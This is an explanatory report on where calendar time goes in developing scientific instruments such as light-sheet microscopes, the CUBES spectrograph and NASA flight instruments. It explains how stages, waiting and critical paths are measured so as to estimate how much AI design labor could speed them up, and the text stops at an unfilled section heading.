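# Where the time goes in developing a scientific instrument, and how much of it AI could save

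## The stages of instrument development and why their lengths matter

A scientific instrument is a device, such as a microscope, a particle detector or a space telescope, that lets people observe or measure something they could not observe or measure well enough without it. Developing a new one starts with the first idea and ends when scientists other than the builders get reliable results from it. A handful of people may develop an instrument at a laboratory bench, while a large space telescope can occupy thousands of people for decades, but both projects go through much the same stages: concept, simulation, detailed design, fabrication, integration, debugging, calibration and adoption.

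The stages are easiest to see in a small instrument. The light-sheet microscope is a good example because several laboratories have published how they built theirs. In ordinary fluorescence microscopy, a biologist attaches glowing molecules to parts of a cell, lights up the whole specimen and collects the glow through a lens. Light from above and below the plane in focus blurs the picture. A light-sheet microscope instead sends a thin sheet of laser light in from the side through one lens and collects the glow through a second lens at right angles to the first. Only the slice in focus lights up, so the picture is sharper and the light does less damage to a living specimen.

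### From the idea to a second laboratory

In the concept stage, the builders decide what the instrument must measure and how well, and choose a principle that could do it. *A high-resolution, easy-to-build light-sheet microscope for subcellular imaging* (Haug, Gałecki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group in Dallas developed a microscope named Altair. The group began by surveying open designs, which have public plans that anyone may copy. Most of these suited embryos and other large specimens and could not show structures inside a cell. One existing type could, but its open version has about 29 optical components in its illumination path, and someone has to align each one. The group wanted the same sharpness, roughly 230 nanometers across the image, with only nine components. The two lenses they chose, however, sit so close together that the specimen has to go on a glass disc only 5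 mm wide.

In the simulation stage, developers test the concept on a computer before buying or machining parts. The Dallas group modeled the path of the light in an optical design program and adjusted the position of each lens until the predicted sheet was about 0.385 micrometers thick across the whole field of view. They then worked out how much machining errors would matter. Standard machining places a hole within 0.005 inches (about 0.13 mm) of its position in the drawing. If the two pins that locate a component are off by that much in opposite directions, the component turns by about 1.45 degrees. Simulations with random combinations of such errors showed that the angle of one moving mirror had the largest effect on the light sheet, and that standard machining would be accurate enough overall.

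Detailed design turns the result into drawings that a workshop can follow. For Altair, this meant transferring the position of every lens into drafting software and laying out one metal baseplate, with pin holes to hold each mount in place. The designers also had to draw adapters for parts that didn't fit a standard mount.

Fabrication covers buying as well as making. Commercial machine shops cut the Altair baseplate from aluminum, the group 3D-printed the first sample chamber, and the lasers, lenses, camera and motorized stages came from suppliers. Haug and colleagues estimate that the whole microscope costs $150,000.

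Integration means putting the parts together into one working instrument. The builders have to steer the laser through all the optics and get the camera, stages and laser to run in step under one control program. Altair's baseplate fixes most positions, but its builders still adjusted the laser, two mirrors and the illumination lens by hand. Such alignment can take days, and aligned parts can drift. *Design and Build of a Customizable Light Sheet* (2023), which gives building instructions for another microscope of the same family, recommends setting up an iris at the far end of the beam each evening as a quick check for drift when work resumes.

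Debugging begins when the assembled instrument does not work as designed. Published papers often omit this stage, but a group in Oslo recorded it step by step. Mossige, Ponomartsev and colleagues (2026), in *From OpenSPIM to FlowSPIM*, started from an open light-sheet microscope. Its designers, Pitrone, Schindelin and colleagues (2013), in *OpenSPIM*, had put the parts list, drawings and assembly videos online so that researchers with no optics training could build it. The Oslo group followed the published protocol but could not get a thin, flat sheet of light. They also found the three alignment mirrors needlessly complicated. They removed all three and replaced a pair of lenses with a single one, which made the beam properly parallel but left them unable to aim it finely enough. Putting two of the mirrors back made aiming much easier, but the sheet was still too curved. Finally, they moved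 an adjustable slit from in front of one lens to behind it, which made the light sheet more even across the field of view.

Each of those rounds was a rework cycle, in which the group found a fault, changed the design, remade or moved the part, and tested again. The rounds had to come one after another because the group could not know that the beam needed its mirrors until they had tried it without them. Builders usually call this work commissioning when they do it where the instrument will be used, as with a camera newly mounted on a telescope.

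Calibration establishes how an instrument's readings relate to known values, and with what uncertainty. The Dallas group imaged fluorescent beads 100 nanometers across, which is smaller than the microscope can resolve, so a bead's width in the image mostly reflects the microscope's blur. The beads measured about 330 nanometers across the image and 464 in depth, or roughly 235 and 350 after a computer removed part of the blur. The light sheet was about 415 nanometers thick, slightly more than the simulation predicted. In practice, calibration and debugging overlap. Kevin Dean, whose laboratory developed Altair, advises new builders in FocalPlane's *Imaging spotlight* (2026) to check the beam first, then the sheet, then the beads, and only then move on to cells, because a fault in the beam will persist through the later steps.

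Adoption is the spread from the builders to other users who get reliable results. Altair is too new to have much of a record of adoption, but OpenSPIM has one. *Light-sheet microscopy for everyone* (Girstmair, Zakrzewski and colleagues, 2016) describes how a group at University College London built an OpenSPIM to watch flatworm embryos develop. The embryos are full of opaque yolk, so the group changed the design to light them from both sides. They also added a second laser color. The group had more than the public instructions to work from, since two of the original designers are co-authors of the paper and one of them designed the sample chamber. They got their first image about seven months after ordering the parts. By then, they estimated, there were some 70 OpenSPIM systems around the world.

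The stages are listed in order for convenience, but projects also return to earlier ones. Vladimirov, Voigt and colleagues (2024), in *Benchtop mesoSPIM*, redesigned a light-sheet microscope for large transparent tissue samples that other laboratories had used for years. Users wanted bigger samples and faster imaging, so the project in effect returned to the concept stage. While testing lenses for the new version, the group was surprised to find that the old version's lens lost sharpness unevenly across the picture at some settings. The lens had performed normally in air, and the fault appeared only when the light passed through a liquid of the kind that surrounds the tissue.

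### Three ways of counting time

The seven months in London are calendar time, which is the time elapsed between two dated events, whether or not anyone was working. Labor time is the number of hours or person-years people work, however that work is spread over the calendar. Waiting time is calendar time in which the instrument does not advance because the builders are waiting for a decision, a payment, a part, a person or a facility.

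The seven months included waiting as well as work. Girstmair and colleagues found assembly fairly easy and describe it as usually the least time-consuming task, but purchasing took a significant amount of time. They dealt with many suppliers, had to collect several quotes for each item, and found that choosing one part changed the specification of others. A workshop had to make some parts to order. Purchasing involved both labor, such as comparing quotes, and waiting for quotes and parts to arrive, and a single figure for the whole period does not separate the two. Connecting the hardware to the computer also took the group longer than it should have. One small driver program for the box that synchronizes the laser and camera led to extra testing and correspondence with the suppliers.

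The start and end dates matter as much as the time between them. The London count starts when the group ordered parts, so it leaves out the concept and most of the design, which the group took from OpenSPIM. It ends at a first image, and the group found it much harder to make long recordings of live embryos from several angles.

Stages are easier to date in large projects, which hold formal reviews between them. At the preliminary design review, a panel accepts an outline design for detailed work. At the final design review, it accepts the detailed design for building. NASA calls this second review the critical design review, which is unrelated to the critical path described below. At delivery, the builders hand over the finished and tested instrument to the spacecraft, telescope or laboratory that will use it. They have normally finished integration and much of the debugging and calibration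 by then, though more of both may follow on site. Benchtop projects seldom hold reviews. Their nearest equivalent to the final design review is the day the custom parts are ordered, since any later change means paying and waiting again.

### Why more staff may not bring the end date forward

Suppose a group has finished its drawings and three tasks remain. An outside workshop must make and deliver a baseplate, which takes 12 weeks from the order; this is the part's lead time. A programmer must write the control software, which takes 8 weeks. Assembly then takes 2 weeks. It cannot start without both the plate and the software, and only one person fits at the bench. The plate and the software can proceed side by side, so the instrument is ready after the longer of the two, plus the assembly:

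max(12, 8) + 2 = 14 weeks

The group now has two people instead of one, and the software takes 4 weeks. The project still takes max(12, 4) + 2 = 14 weeks, and it still requires 10 person-weeks of labor. The only difference is that the group now waits for the plate from week 4 instead of week 8.

The plate followed by the assembly is the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. Only shortening this chain brings the end date forward. Which tasks belong to it depends on all the other durations, as a faster workshop shows:

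| Case | Baseplate (weeks) | Software (weeks) | Assembly (weeks) | Finished after (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 12 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Two people | 12 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| One person, faster workshop | 6 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Two people, faster workshop | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

If the plate arrives after 6 weeks, the software is the longer task and the second person saves two weeks. So extra staff, or a faster substitute for staff, can save time in one project and none in another that looks much the same. The example also leaves out the drawings, which the workshop needs before it can start. If they were still unfinished, every week saved on drawing would bring the end date forward by a week. In real projects, two programmers rarely finish in half the time of one, and a late part or an unexpected fault can change the critical path partway through.

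### The forecasts and the question they raise

How long instrument development takes matters to the rest of science because many measurements cannot begin until someone has built the instrument for them. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guesses that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. He counts advanced microscopes among these discoveries, along with gene editing and genome sequencing. New microscopes are slow to reach most biologists. According to Haug and colleagues, it often takes close to a decade to go from conceiving an instrument to selling it commercially.

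Amodei forecasts that AI systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies, could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is more cautious about physical work, because he thinks experiments and hardware design involve unavoidable delay and must be repeated some minimum number of times to learn what nobody could deduce. He therefore doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, since people would have to get things like microscope design right the first time, although he thinks a great deal could happen in parallel.

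William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar forecast for technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a March 2025 paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers. They expect physical labor, laboratory equipment and experiments that must run in sequence to slow progress but not to prevent this acceleration, partly because fields that need little physical work could raise the average and partly because abundant AI research would get far more out of each experiment.

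Both forecasts concern whole fields and assume AI that does more than think. Amodei's systems order materials and direct laboratory robots and human staff, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to take over much manual work eventually. A narrower question is how much sooner a single instrument would be in use if AI systems did the design, simulation, analysis and documentation that engineers and scientists do now (AI design labor, for short), while workshops, suppliers and test benches stayed as they are. The usual measure is the speed-up factor, the old calendar time divided by the new. In the example with the 12-week baseplate, software that took no time would give a factor of 14/14, or 1. The factor for a real instrument could be higher if waiting for drawings delays the order for parts, or if a better design would spare its builders some of the rounds that the Oslo group went through.

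## How to split a project's history into stages

Estimating how much time AI design labor would save requires knowing how long design takes now. Builders rarely publish that figure, so an estimator has to work it out from dates in papers, contracts and announcements. The estimator chooses a start event and an end event, dates the milestones between them, and assigns every month either to a stage or to waiting. Depending on the choices made at each step, design can account for anywhere from a fifth to two thirds of the same project's total time.

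CUBES, the Cassegrain U-Band Efficient Spectrograph, is a good worked example because its builders have published schedules for it since 2014. A spectrograph spreads starlight by wavelength, which lets astronomers work out what a star is made of. CUBES will do this for near-ultraviolet light at the Very Large Telescope in Chile, a group of four 8.2-meter telescopes belonging to the European Southern Observatory (ESO). A consortium of institutes led by Italy's National Institute of Astrophysics is developing the instrument for ESO. It is unfinished, so its timeline mixes actual and planned dates.

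### Choosing the start and the end

A project's length can be measured from the first idea, the start of a funded study or the signing of a contract. The first idea suits the question of how long science waits for a new instrument, but it seldom has an exact date, and years may pass before anyone works on it seriously. A contract has an exact date but may be signed well after design work begins. The design of MOSAIC, a spectrograph for ESO's next and much larger telescope, entered its current phase on 15 March 2023, according to the MOSAIC consortium's development plan. ESO signed the agreement for its design and construction only in December 2025, as the French institute IRAP announced in *ESO signs agreement for MOSAIC instrument on the ELT* (2025). Measuring from the contract would leave out those 33 months of design work.

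Even at one observatory, contracts don't mark the same point in every project. ESO signed the CUBES contract after the concept study and before preliminary design, but signed the MOSAIC contract when preliminary design was already under way. The start of a funded study is usually the best compromise, because it has a date and people are working from then on.

A project's end can be defined as delivery, the first data, the first accepted result or routine use by others. ESO, for example, accepts an instrument twice. At preliminary acceptance in Europe, the closest equivalent to delivery, it checks the finished instrument against the specifications and authorizes shipping. At preliminary acceptance in Chile, it checks the instrument again on the sky, after the first data but before other astronomers can use it. A comparison of engineering teams' work can reasonably stop at delivery, but a forecast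 of scientific progress has to run at least until other scientists get results.

It is hard to use a published round number without knowing these two events. In a talk, ESO (2026) said that a new instrument takes one decade and a new telescope or observatory takes two or more. CUBES fits the one-decade figure if we count from its funded study in 2020, but it will take more than 17 years if we count from an earlier study of the same idea in 2012.

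### Dating the milestones

Formal reviews and contracts give the firmest dates. ESO runs its projects on the stage-gate model, in which a project must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. The conference paper *CUBES, the Cassegrain U-Band Efficient Spectrograph* (Cristiani, Alcalá and colleagues, 2022) dates the concept study from June 2020 to a closing review in June 2021. *CUBES, the Cassegrain U-Band Efficient Spectrograph for the VLT* (2022), the same group's article for ESO's journal, gives 15 February 2022 as the day the construction agreement took effect. For a benchtop project, the dates can come from order confirmations, invoices, saved versions of the design files and the first stored image.

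For every date, the estimator should note when the source was written and whether the event had already happened. *CUBES, the Cassegrain U-Band Efficient Spectrograph* (Genoni, Dekker and colleagues, 2024) describes the final design review as "foreseen in October 2024". Although that date has passed, the description shows only what the consortium expected, so a later document has to confirm that the review happened. ESO's *CUBES* status page lists it as passed in the fourth quarter of 2024.

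Even then, a review can have more than one date. ESO announced on 7 August 2025, ten months after the review, that CUBES had passed and that manufacture could go ahead (*Final design for new VLT instrument CUBES completed*, 2025). The published dates don't show whether those months went into settling points the reviewers raised or the announcement came late. An estimator can use either date for the end of design, but has to say which and use the same kind of date for every project in a comparison.

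Sources sometimes give conflicting dates for the same event. Genoni and colleagues put the preliminary design review at the end of 2022, while ESO puts it in the fourth quarter of 2023. The 2022 date fits better with two reviews of parts with long lead times. Genoni and colleagues report that these took place in July and November 2023, during detailed design, which follows the preliminary review. With ESO's date, preliminary design would take 22 months instead of 10, and detailed design 10 instead of 22. The two stages total 32 months either way, so the conflict matters only to someone who needs the length of each.

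### Overlaps, waiting and rework

Stages overlap, and adding up their lengths can then give more time than actually passed. The CUBES consortium began buying some parts while detailed design was still going on. If building starts with the parts review of July 2023, it lasts 59 months up to the planned acceptance in Europe in June 2028. Detailed design takes 22 months, and the two overlap by 15:

22 + 59 − 15 = 66 months

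The simplest remedy is to count the shared months as part of the earlier stage, whose review opens the next one. For CUBES that is detailed design, which leaves 44 months for building and testing. The drawback is that a part ordered in 2023 could still determine the end date, so a note beside the table should mention the overlap.

Long stages are worth dividing where the documents give dates for checkpoints within them. The MOSAIC plan allows 24 months from the final design review to the integration readiness review, another 12 to the test readiness review, and 3 more to acceptance in Europe. Cristiani and colleagues mention a similar checkpoint for CUBES but don't date it, so its building and testing have to stay in one stage.

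This report lists waiting time separately. The CUBES concept study ended in June 2021, ESO's Council endorsed the project at the end of that year, and the agreement followed in February 2022, eight months after the study ended. BlueMUSE, another spectrograph for the Very Large Telescope, passed its concept review in late February 2025. Its team expected construction to start at the end of that year, according to BlueMUSE's *Phase A Review* (2025), but ESO signed the agreement on 30 January 2026, 11 months after the review, according to its announcement, *BlueMUSE* (2026). Team members may well have kept working during these periods, but the projects could not formally move on.

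Other waiting happens within the stages and is harder to find. ESO's reviewers had 30 documents to read for the BlueMUSE concept review, and a timeline would normally count that reading time as part of the concept stage. MOSAIC's plan has a separate milestone for funding approval, one quarter after the preliminary design review. If a document gives dates for a wait like this, the wait should be subtracted from the stage's length. Otherwise, the stage's length is an upper limit on the time spent designing.

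An estimator also needs a rule for assigning rework to a stage. Suppose a lens mount takes 3 months to design, 6 to make and 2 to test, and the test reveals a mistake in the design. Correcting the drawing takes 1 month, remaking the mount 6 and testing it again 2, so 9 of the project's 20 months are rework. Design takes up 12 months, or 60% of the total, if the estimator assigns the rework to the stage that caused the fault (design), but 3 months, or 15%, if they assign it to the stage that revealed the fault (testing).

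Both figures are useful. Assigning rework to the stage that caused it shows that a better design could have saved the full 9 months. Faster designing could have saved at most the 4 months of drawing. Project documents usually record when a fault was found, but less often why it arose, so the practical rule is to assign rework to the stage in which the fault was found and to note the cause, where known, in a separate column.

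The cause is not always clear, even to a careful reader. Bissell, Seifert and colleagues (2026) mention in *CUBES* that a manufacturing design review led the designers to add parts to the camera barrels that compensate for temperature changes. This is design work if classified by cause, although the review's name would place it under manufacture. It probably took little time, because the consortium still described manufacture as upcoming.

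### The CUBES timeline

With these rules, and with the schedule that Genoni and colleagues gave in 2024, the project divides as follows:

| Stage | From | To | Months | Status of the end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept study | June 2020 | June 2021 | 12 | Actual |
| Approval and contract (waiting) | June 2021 | February 2022 | 8 | Actual |
| Preliminary design | February 2022 | End of 2022 | 10 | Actual, though ESO gives late 2023 |
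| Detailed design | End of 2022 | October 2024 | 22 | Planned; ESO later confirmed the quarter |
| Building and testing | October 2024 | June 2028 | 44 | Planned |
| Shipping and commissioning | June 2028 | September 2029 | 15 | Planned |
| Total | June 2020 | September 2029 | 111 | |

Only the first 52 months are history. The other 59, more than half of the total, were still a plan when the consortium published them, so anyone who copies the table without its last column presents planned time as actual time.

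As of April 2026, ESO expected acceptance in Europe in the first quarter of 2029, seven to nine months later than in the 2024 schedule. It expected to move the instrument to the observatory in the third quarter, commission it in the fourth, and begin scientific observations in 2030. ESO's *CUBES* page for the general public still gives 2029 as the planned year of first light, which is consistent because first light comes before regular observing. ESO described the current stage as manufacture, assembly, integration and testing, but in July 2026 Bissell and colleagues called the same stage "upcoming", so a stage can officially begin well before much of its work does.

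If commissioning finishes at the end of 2029, the total rises only from 111 to about 114 months, even though delivery slips by more than that. The new dates leave about nine months between acceptance in Europe and commissioning, while the older schedule had 15 months between the two acceptances. These intervals are not measured between quite the same events, but the last stage has apparently been shortened to absorb part of the delivery delay, and it won't be clear whether the remaining time is enough until the instrument is on the telescope.

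The schedule had slipped before. In 2022, the construction agreement allowed 77 months until acceptance in Chile, which meant July 2028, and Cristiani and colleagues expected astronomers to have access to the instrument that year. By 2024, planned acceptance was 14 months later, in September 2029. Design accounted for about two of those months, since the final design review came about 32 months after the contract instead of the planned 30 or so. The rest came from longer estimates for stages that had mostly not begun.

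That reading depends on counting October 2024 as the end of design. If design ended in August 2025, when ESO announced its approval, it took 42 months and overran by a year. The latest delay in delivery is also close to the ten months between those dates. A delay of that length would be expected if manufacture had to wait for approval, but ESO has not given a reason for it.

An estimator should also check whether the stages in a plan add up to its end date. In their conference paper, Cristiani and colleagues allowed two and a half years for design and three for everything from manufacture to scientific use. Counted from February 2022, those stages would end in August 2027, but they gave 2028 as the date of availability. The durations are probably rounded, and an estimator who used them instead of the contract's 77 months would underestimate the total by almost a year.

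### How the choice of clock changes the design share

The design share is the time spent on the concept study, preliminary design and detailed design, divided by the total. For the 2024 schedule it is

(12 + 10 + 22) / 111 = 44 / 111, or about 40%

Other start and end events give other shares:

| Clock | Total (months) | Design (months) | Design share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded study to acceptance in Chile | 111 | 44 | 40% |
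| Funded study to delivery | 96 | 44 | 46% |
| Contract to acceptance in Chile | 91 | 32 | 35% |
| Contract to delivery | 76 | 32 | 42% |

Ending the count at delivery raises design's share of the time because it leaves out 15 months in which nobody was designing. Starting at the contract lowers the share because it leaves out the concept study. The effect of starting at the contract is larger for MOSAIC. Design takes up about 59% of the time from March 2023 to the planned acceptance in Chile in early 2034, but only about 45% if the count starts at the contract.

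Starting the clock at the idea has the largest effect on the split. The concept for CUBES goes back at least to a 2012 study, when it was a joint project of ESO and Brazilian institutes. Evans, Barbuy and colleagues returned to it in *Revisiting the science case for near-UV spectroscopy with the VLT* (2018), and ESO called for proposals in January 2020. Counted from the middle of 2012, the project runs for 207 months. The design share is 140/207, or 68%, if the eight years before June 2020 all count as design, and 44/207, or 21%, if they all count as waiting.

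The true share lies between the two figures, probably nearer the lower one. The 2012 study was design work, and if it took a year, as the second one did, the share is 27%. Some development also went on during the gap. Evans, Barbuy and colleagues, in their 2019 talk *Near-UV spectroscopy with the VLT*, named the grating, the component that spreads the light, as the key technical area that needed more research after the first study. A German institute had made a prototype by 2018 with money from a Brazilian research foundation. That work gets its own line because faster drawing or simulation would not replace making and testing a prototype.

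Short gaps are easier to miss than long ones, but they can still distort the estimate. Counting the eight months of approval before the CUBES contract as design would raise the design share from 40% to 47%. The estimator would then wrongly assume that AI design labor could shorten the wait for a council decision.

### Abandoned attempts and person-years

The first version of CUBES also shows why a list of finished instruments gives too favorable a picture. *CUBES* (Barbuy, Bawden Macanhan and colleagues, 2014) gives a planned installation date of 2017 or 2018. The team kept the design simple, arguing that a less complex instrument is quicker to design and build. By July 2014, the date had moved to 2018 or 2019 (Bristow, Barbuy and colleagues, 2014, *Introducing CUBES*). That consortium never installed the instrument. Once the present CUBES is working, a list of finished instruments could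 include the project that started in 2020 and leave out the one that started in 2012.

Each attempt should therefore have its own row, with the last stage it reached. Unfinished projects should be listed too, with their time so far as a minimum duration. By December 2026, for example, 78 months had passed since the funded study for CUBES began, so its duration should be recorded as more than 78 months. Leaving such projects out until they finish biases any average across projects toward the quick ones.

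The other common error is to read labor time as calendar time. In their 2019 talk, Evans and colleagues estimated that CUBES would take 30 to 35 full-time equivalents, meaning person-years of work, over four years. That is 7.5 to 9 people working full time. Converting 35 person-years to months gives 420 person-months of labor, which doesn't show when the project would end. Evans and colleagues called their figures order-of-magnitude estimates, and the agreement that ESO signed less than three years later allowed 77 months, compared with the 48 they had expected.

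## What the records of finished projects show

Records of finished instruments give a better idea of how long each stage usually takes than CUBES, which is a single unfinished project. The most detailed public set appears to be for instruments that flew on NASA spacecraft. On average, these instruments spent a little under half of their development time in design and the rest in building and testing. Most of the delay came after reviewers accepted the final design.

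### Eighty-six instruments on NASA missions

*Instrument Schedule Delays Potential Impact on Mission Development Cost* (Ringler, Chapman and colleagues, 2011) compares planned and actual dates for 86 instruments on 32 missions, from small satellites that study the Sun to the Chandra and Spitzer space telescopes. The dates come from NASA's cost records, presentations at project milestones and monthly management reports. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space projects, put the data set together with NASA.

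Their development times run from the start of preliminary design, which NASA calls Phase B, until the builders deliver the instrument to the spacecraft. The planned figures are what each project expected at the start of that phase.

| Stage | Planned (months) | Actual (months) | Delay (months) | Share of actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design, to the preliminary design review | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 21% |
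| Detailed design, to the final design review | 8.8 | 10.9 | 2.1 | 26% |
| Building and testing, to delivery | 15.1 | 22.6 | 7.5 | 53% |
| Total | 32.2 | 42.6 | 10.4 | 100% |

Design took 20 months (9.1 + 10.9), or 47% of the total. The equivalent share for CUBES, from contract to delivery, is 42%. The shares are fairly close, considering that CUBES is a ground-based instrument with a schedule almost twice as long.

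The NASA teams had expected design to take 17.1 of 32.2 months, or 53%. Preliminary design took 9% longer than planned and detailed design 25% longer, but the next stage, building and testing, took 50% longer and accounted for 7.5 of the 10.4 months of delay. Estimates of design's share of the time that are based on initial schedules are therefore probably too high.

These figures show when the delays occurred but not what caused them. A design mistake found during testing counts here as a testing delay, as in the lens mount example. Bitten and Mahr note in *Instrument Schedule Delays* that problems usually emerge late in a project, when they are harder to work around. Ringler and colleagues say they found trends and correlations, not causes.

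The National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations from Primary References* summarizes earlier NASA studies that give only weak hints about whether more design work would have prevented some of the later delays. These hints concern cost rather than time. One study found a possible link between doing a lot of work before the final design review and lower cost growth afterwards, but no link between cost growth and the share of the money that projects had spent by that review.

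The 53% for building and testing also combines fabrication, assembly, debugging and whatever calibration the builders do before delivery, and the published averages do not separate them. The boundary between this work and design is blurred too, as it was for CUBES.

The clock also leaves out the concept stage and everything after delivery. In the 2024 schedule for CUBES, those periods take 35 months, in addition to the 76 months that such a clock would count.

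Delays vary widely around the averages. *Instrument First, Spacecraft Second (IFSS)* (Bitten, Mahr and Freaner, 2011) plots the delays of 64 NASA instruments, which on average took 33% longer than planned. Almost half overran by more than 30%, and 14% by more than 60%.

The averages for single stages may also be based on fewer than 86 instruments. When Ringler and colleagues sort the building and testing times by mass or by type, their groups contain only 44 instruments altogether, presumably because the records of the others lack a date for the final design review. The average total time seems reliable enough, since their averages by destination cover all 86 instruments and, weighted by group size, come to about 44 months, close to the 42.6 in the table.

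### Differences by mass and type

Heavier instruments took longer and ran later:

| Mass | Whole development, planned (months) | Whole development, actual (months) | Building and testing, planned (months) | Building and testing, actual (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 kg | 28 | 35 | 14 | 15 |
| 10–50 kg | 30 | 38 | 14 | 19 |
| 50–100 kg | 40 | 52 | 18 | 28 |
| 100–500 kg | 41 | 57 | 15 | 31 |
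| Over 500 kg | 49 | 69 | 27 | 37 |

Instruments of 100 to 500 kg took about twice as long to build and test as their teams had planned. Those under 10 kg took only a month longer than planned, and instruments that use less than 10 watts took exactly the 15 months in their plans. Yet the lightest instruments were seven months late overall. Their delays may have come mostly during design, unlike those of the set as a whole. This is tentative because the two pairs of columns don't cover the same instruments and some groups are tiny. Only two of the heaviest instruments have a figure for building and testing.

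The lightest group is a poor stand-in for benchtop instruments, none of which are in the set. A 10 kg spacecraft instrument has to survive a launch and then work for years without repair, while the builders of a microscope can move a slit or a mirror at any time. The London group got a first image from its light-sheet microscope about seven months after ordering parts, less than half the building and testing time of even the lightest NASA instruments. Nobody seems to have compiled a comparable set for laboratory instruments.

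Development time also varied by type of instrument. Active optical instruments, such as laser altimeters, send out a signal and measure what comes back. They took 58 months on average against a plan of 41, although the set has only five. Passive optical instruments, such as cameras and telescopes, only collect light. They make up more than half of the set and took 46 months instead of the planned 36. Among the passive instruments, telescopes overran the most, taking 53 months instead of 36. X-ray instruments took 37 months, and instruments that sort particles by mass took 35. Building and testing took 55 or 56% of the time for optical and X-ray instruments but about 47% for the mass-sorting ones.

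Mass and type are hard to separate as explanations, since a large telescope is both heavy and optical. Neither predicts much about a single project. Instruments of 10 to 50 kg were 7.8 months late on average, with a standard deviation of 7.7 months, so being on time and being more than a year late were both fairly common.

### Whether fixed launch dates speed up the work

A spacecraft bound for another planet can leave only when the planets are suitably placed, and a team that misses this launch window may have to wait a year or more for the next one. If deadlines make people work faster, instruments for such missions should take less time. They did:

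| Destination | Instruments | Planned (months) | Actual (months) | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 6 | 31 | 36 | 14% |
| Planets | 16 | 28 | 36 | 30% |
| Comets and asteroids | 6 | 29 | 38 | 30% |
| Earth orbit | 50 | 36 | 47 | 30% |
| Lagrange points, or orbits ahead of or behind the Earth | 8 | 40 | 54 | 37% |

Planetary instruments took 11 months less to develop than instruments for Earth orbit, but their planned schedules were already 8 months shorter. Both groups overran their schedules by 30%. If a deadline had kept the planetary teams on schedule, their overrun should have been smaller.

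The plans may have been short because the launch date left no more time, or because the instruments were smaller or simpler. Ringler and colleagues don't give masses by destination, but planetary instruments took 36 months, about as long as instruments under 50 kg took across the whole set. If most planetary instruments were that light, their mass could explain the whole difference.

Data on whole missions make a better case for deadlines. They are relevant here because instruments often delay missions. *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends* (Bitten, 2008) breaks down the problems of 40 NASA missions. Its percentages imply that 27 grew in cost or duration because of difficulties within the project, and that 17 of those 27 had trouble with their instruments.

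*Comparison of ESA and NASA Acquisition Approaches* (Joumier, Freaner and colleagues, 2012) covers 32 NASA missions and 21 from the European Space Agency (ESA). Planetary missions took about 53 months at both agencies from the start of preliminary design to launch. Astrophysics and Earth observation missions took about 70 months at NASA and 98 at ESA. Planetary missions overran by 16% at NASA and 9% at ESA, while the averages for other fields were between 38 and 48%. The one exception is NASA's missions to study the Sun and its surroundings, which took only 56 months without the same pressure, perhaps because several were small.

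The planetary spacecraft do not seem to have been simpler. Bitten reproduces a comparison from 2000 that scores each spacecraft's complexity from features such as power, pointing accuracy and number of instruments. Planetary missions averaged 82% and Earth-orbiting ones 60%, yet the planetary missions took 41 months to develop and the others 46. The score describes the whole spacecraft, so its instruments could still have been small.

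Meeting a fixed date added to the cost of NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers. An assessment found the 33 months available for development too short for machines so complex. The project brought staff in early, worked double and triple shifts, and built extra test equipment. Its cost rose from $299 million to $420 million.

Keeping to schedule may have made some missions less reliable. In another of Bitten's comparisons, 10 planetary missions overran by 4% on average, against 38% for 56 missions in Earth orbit. Three of the 10 planetary missions succeeded fully and 3 failed completely, while 84% of the Earth-orbiting missions succeeded fully. *The effect of schedule constraints on the success of planetary missions* (2003), the source of these figures, treats fixed launch dates as one apparent contributor to the failures. But long journeys and landings are also dangerous, and ten missions are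 too few to separate the two explanations.

The rovers in Joumier and colleagues' data set took far less time than the 53-month average, so that average is not a lower limit for all missions, although the paper suggests it could be.

A launch window probably shortens a mission, because teams work longer hours, spend more money and take more risks. It is unclear how much it shortens the development of a single instrument. If instruments were 30% late while planetary missions were only 9 to 16% late, the missions must have made up part of the instruments' delay in the time between delivery and launch. Some missions still miss their window. Psyche, a mission to a metal-rich asteroid, launched a year late in 2023, partly because it lacked staff in critical positions, according to *NASA* (2026), a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the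 US Congress.

### Instruments for large telescopes

Ground-based observatories have no launch windows, and ESO's projects ran further over schedule than NASA's. In 2023 ESO reviewed six recent projects at the Very Large Telescope, four of them instruments and two upgrades to equipment that several instruments share. Colless, Cirasuolo and colleagues (2024) report that these projects took 1.3 to 2.5 times as long as planned from kick-off to acceptance in Europe, with a mean of 1.8. The same ratio for the NASA instruments is 42.6/32.2, or about 1.3.

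All six ESO projects had most of their delay between the final design review and acceptance, as the NASA instruments did on average. Six projects at one observatory are a small sample, but the agreement is some evidence of a general pattern because ESO and NASA build different instruments under different rules. The panel also found that the ESO projects had underestimated how much coordination with the existing telescope equipment they would need, which may help explain their larger overruns.

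The four projects led by outside consortia took an average of 80 months (6.7 years) to reach acceptance in Europe. ESO's current dates for CUBES imply 83 to 85 months from contract to the same point, so its schedule is now about as long as earlier instruments took with their overruns included.

Besides running late, the projects took ESO's own staff an average of 1.9 times the planned person-years, but Colless and colleagues could find no record of how much labor the consortia used. Without that figure, nobody can tell from these projects how much of the delay came from extra work and how much from waiting.

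*Ground-Based Astronomical Instrumentation Development in the United States*, by the American instrument builders Smee and Hill (2021), gives estimates that cover more of the process, from the start of conceptual design to commissioning. For an instrument on an 8-meter telescope, the realistic minimum is six years, and eight to ten is "not unheard of". Smee and Hill expect instruments for the coming 30-meter class telescopes to take at least ten years, and they report that two spectrographs, HARMONI and G-CLEF, are likely to take 20.

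These figures are the judgments of experienced people, not statistics. Six years looks hard to achieve at ESO, where the consortium-led projects needed 6.7 years, excluding the concept study and the work in Chile. CUBES, at about nine and a half years from its funded study to the end of commissioning, falls within the eight-to-ten-year range.

### Surveys and newer records

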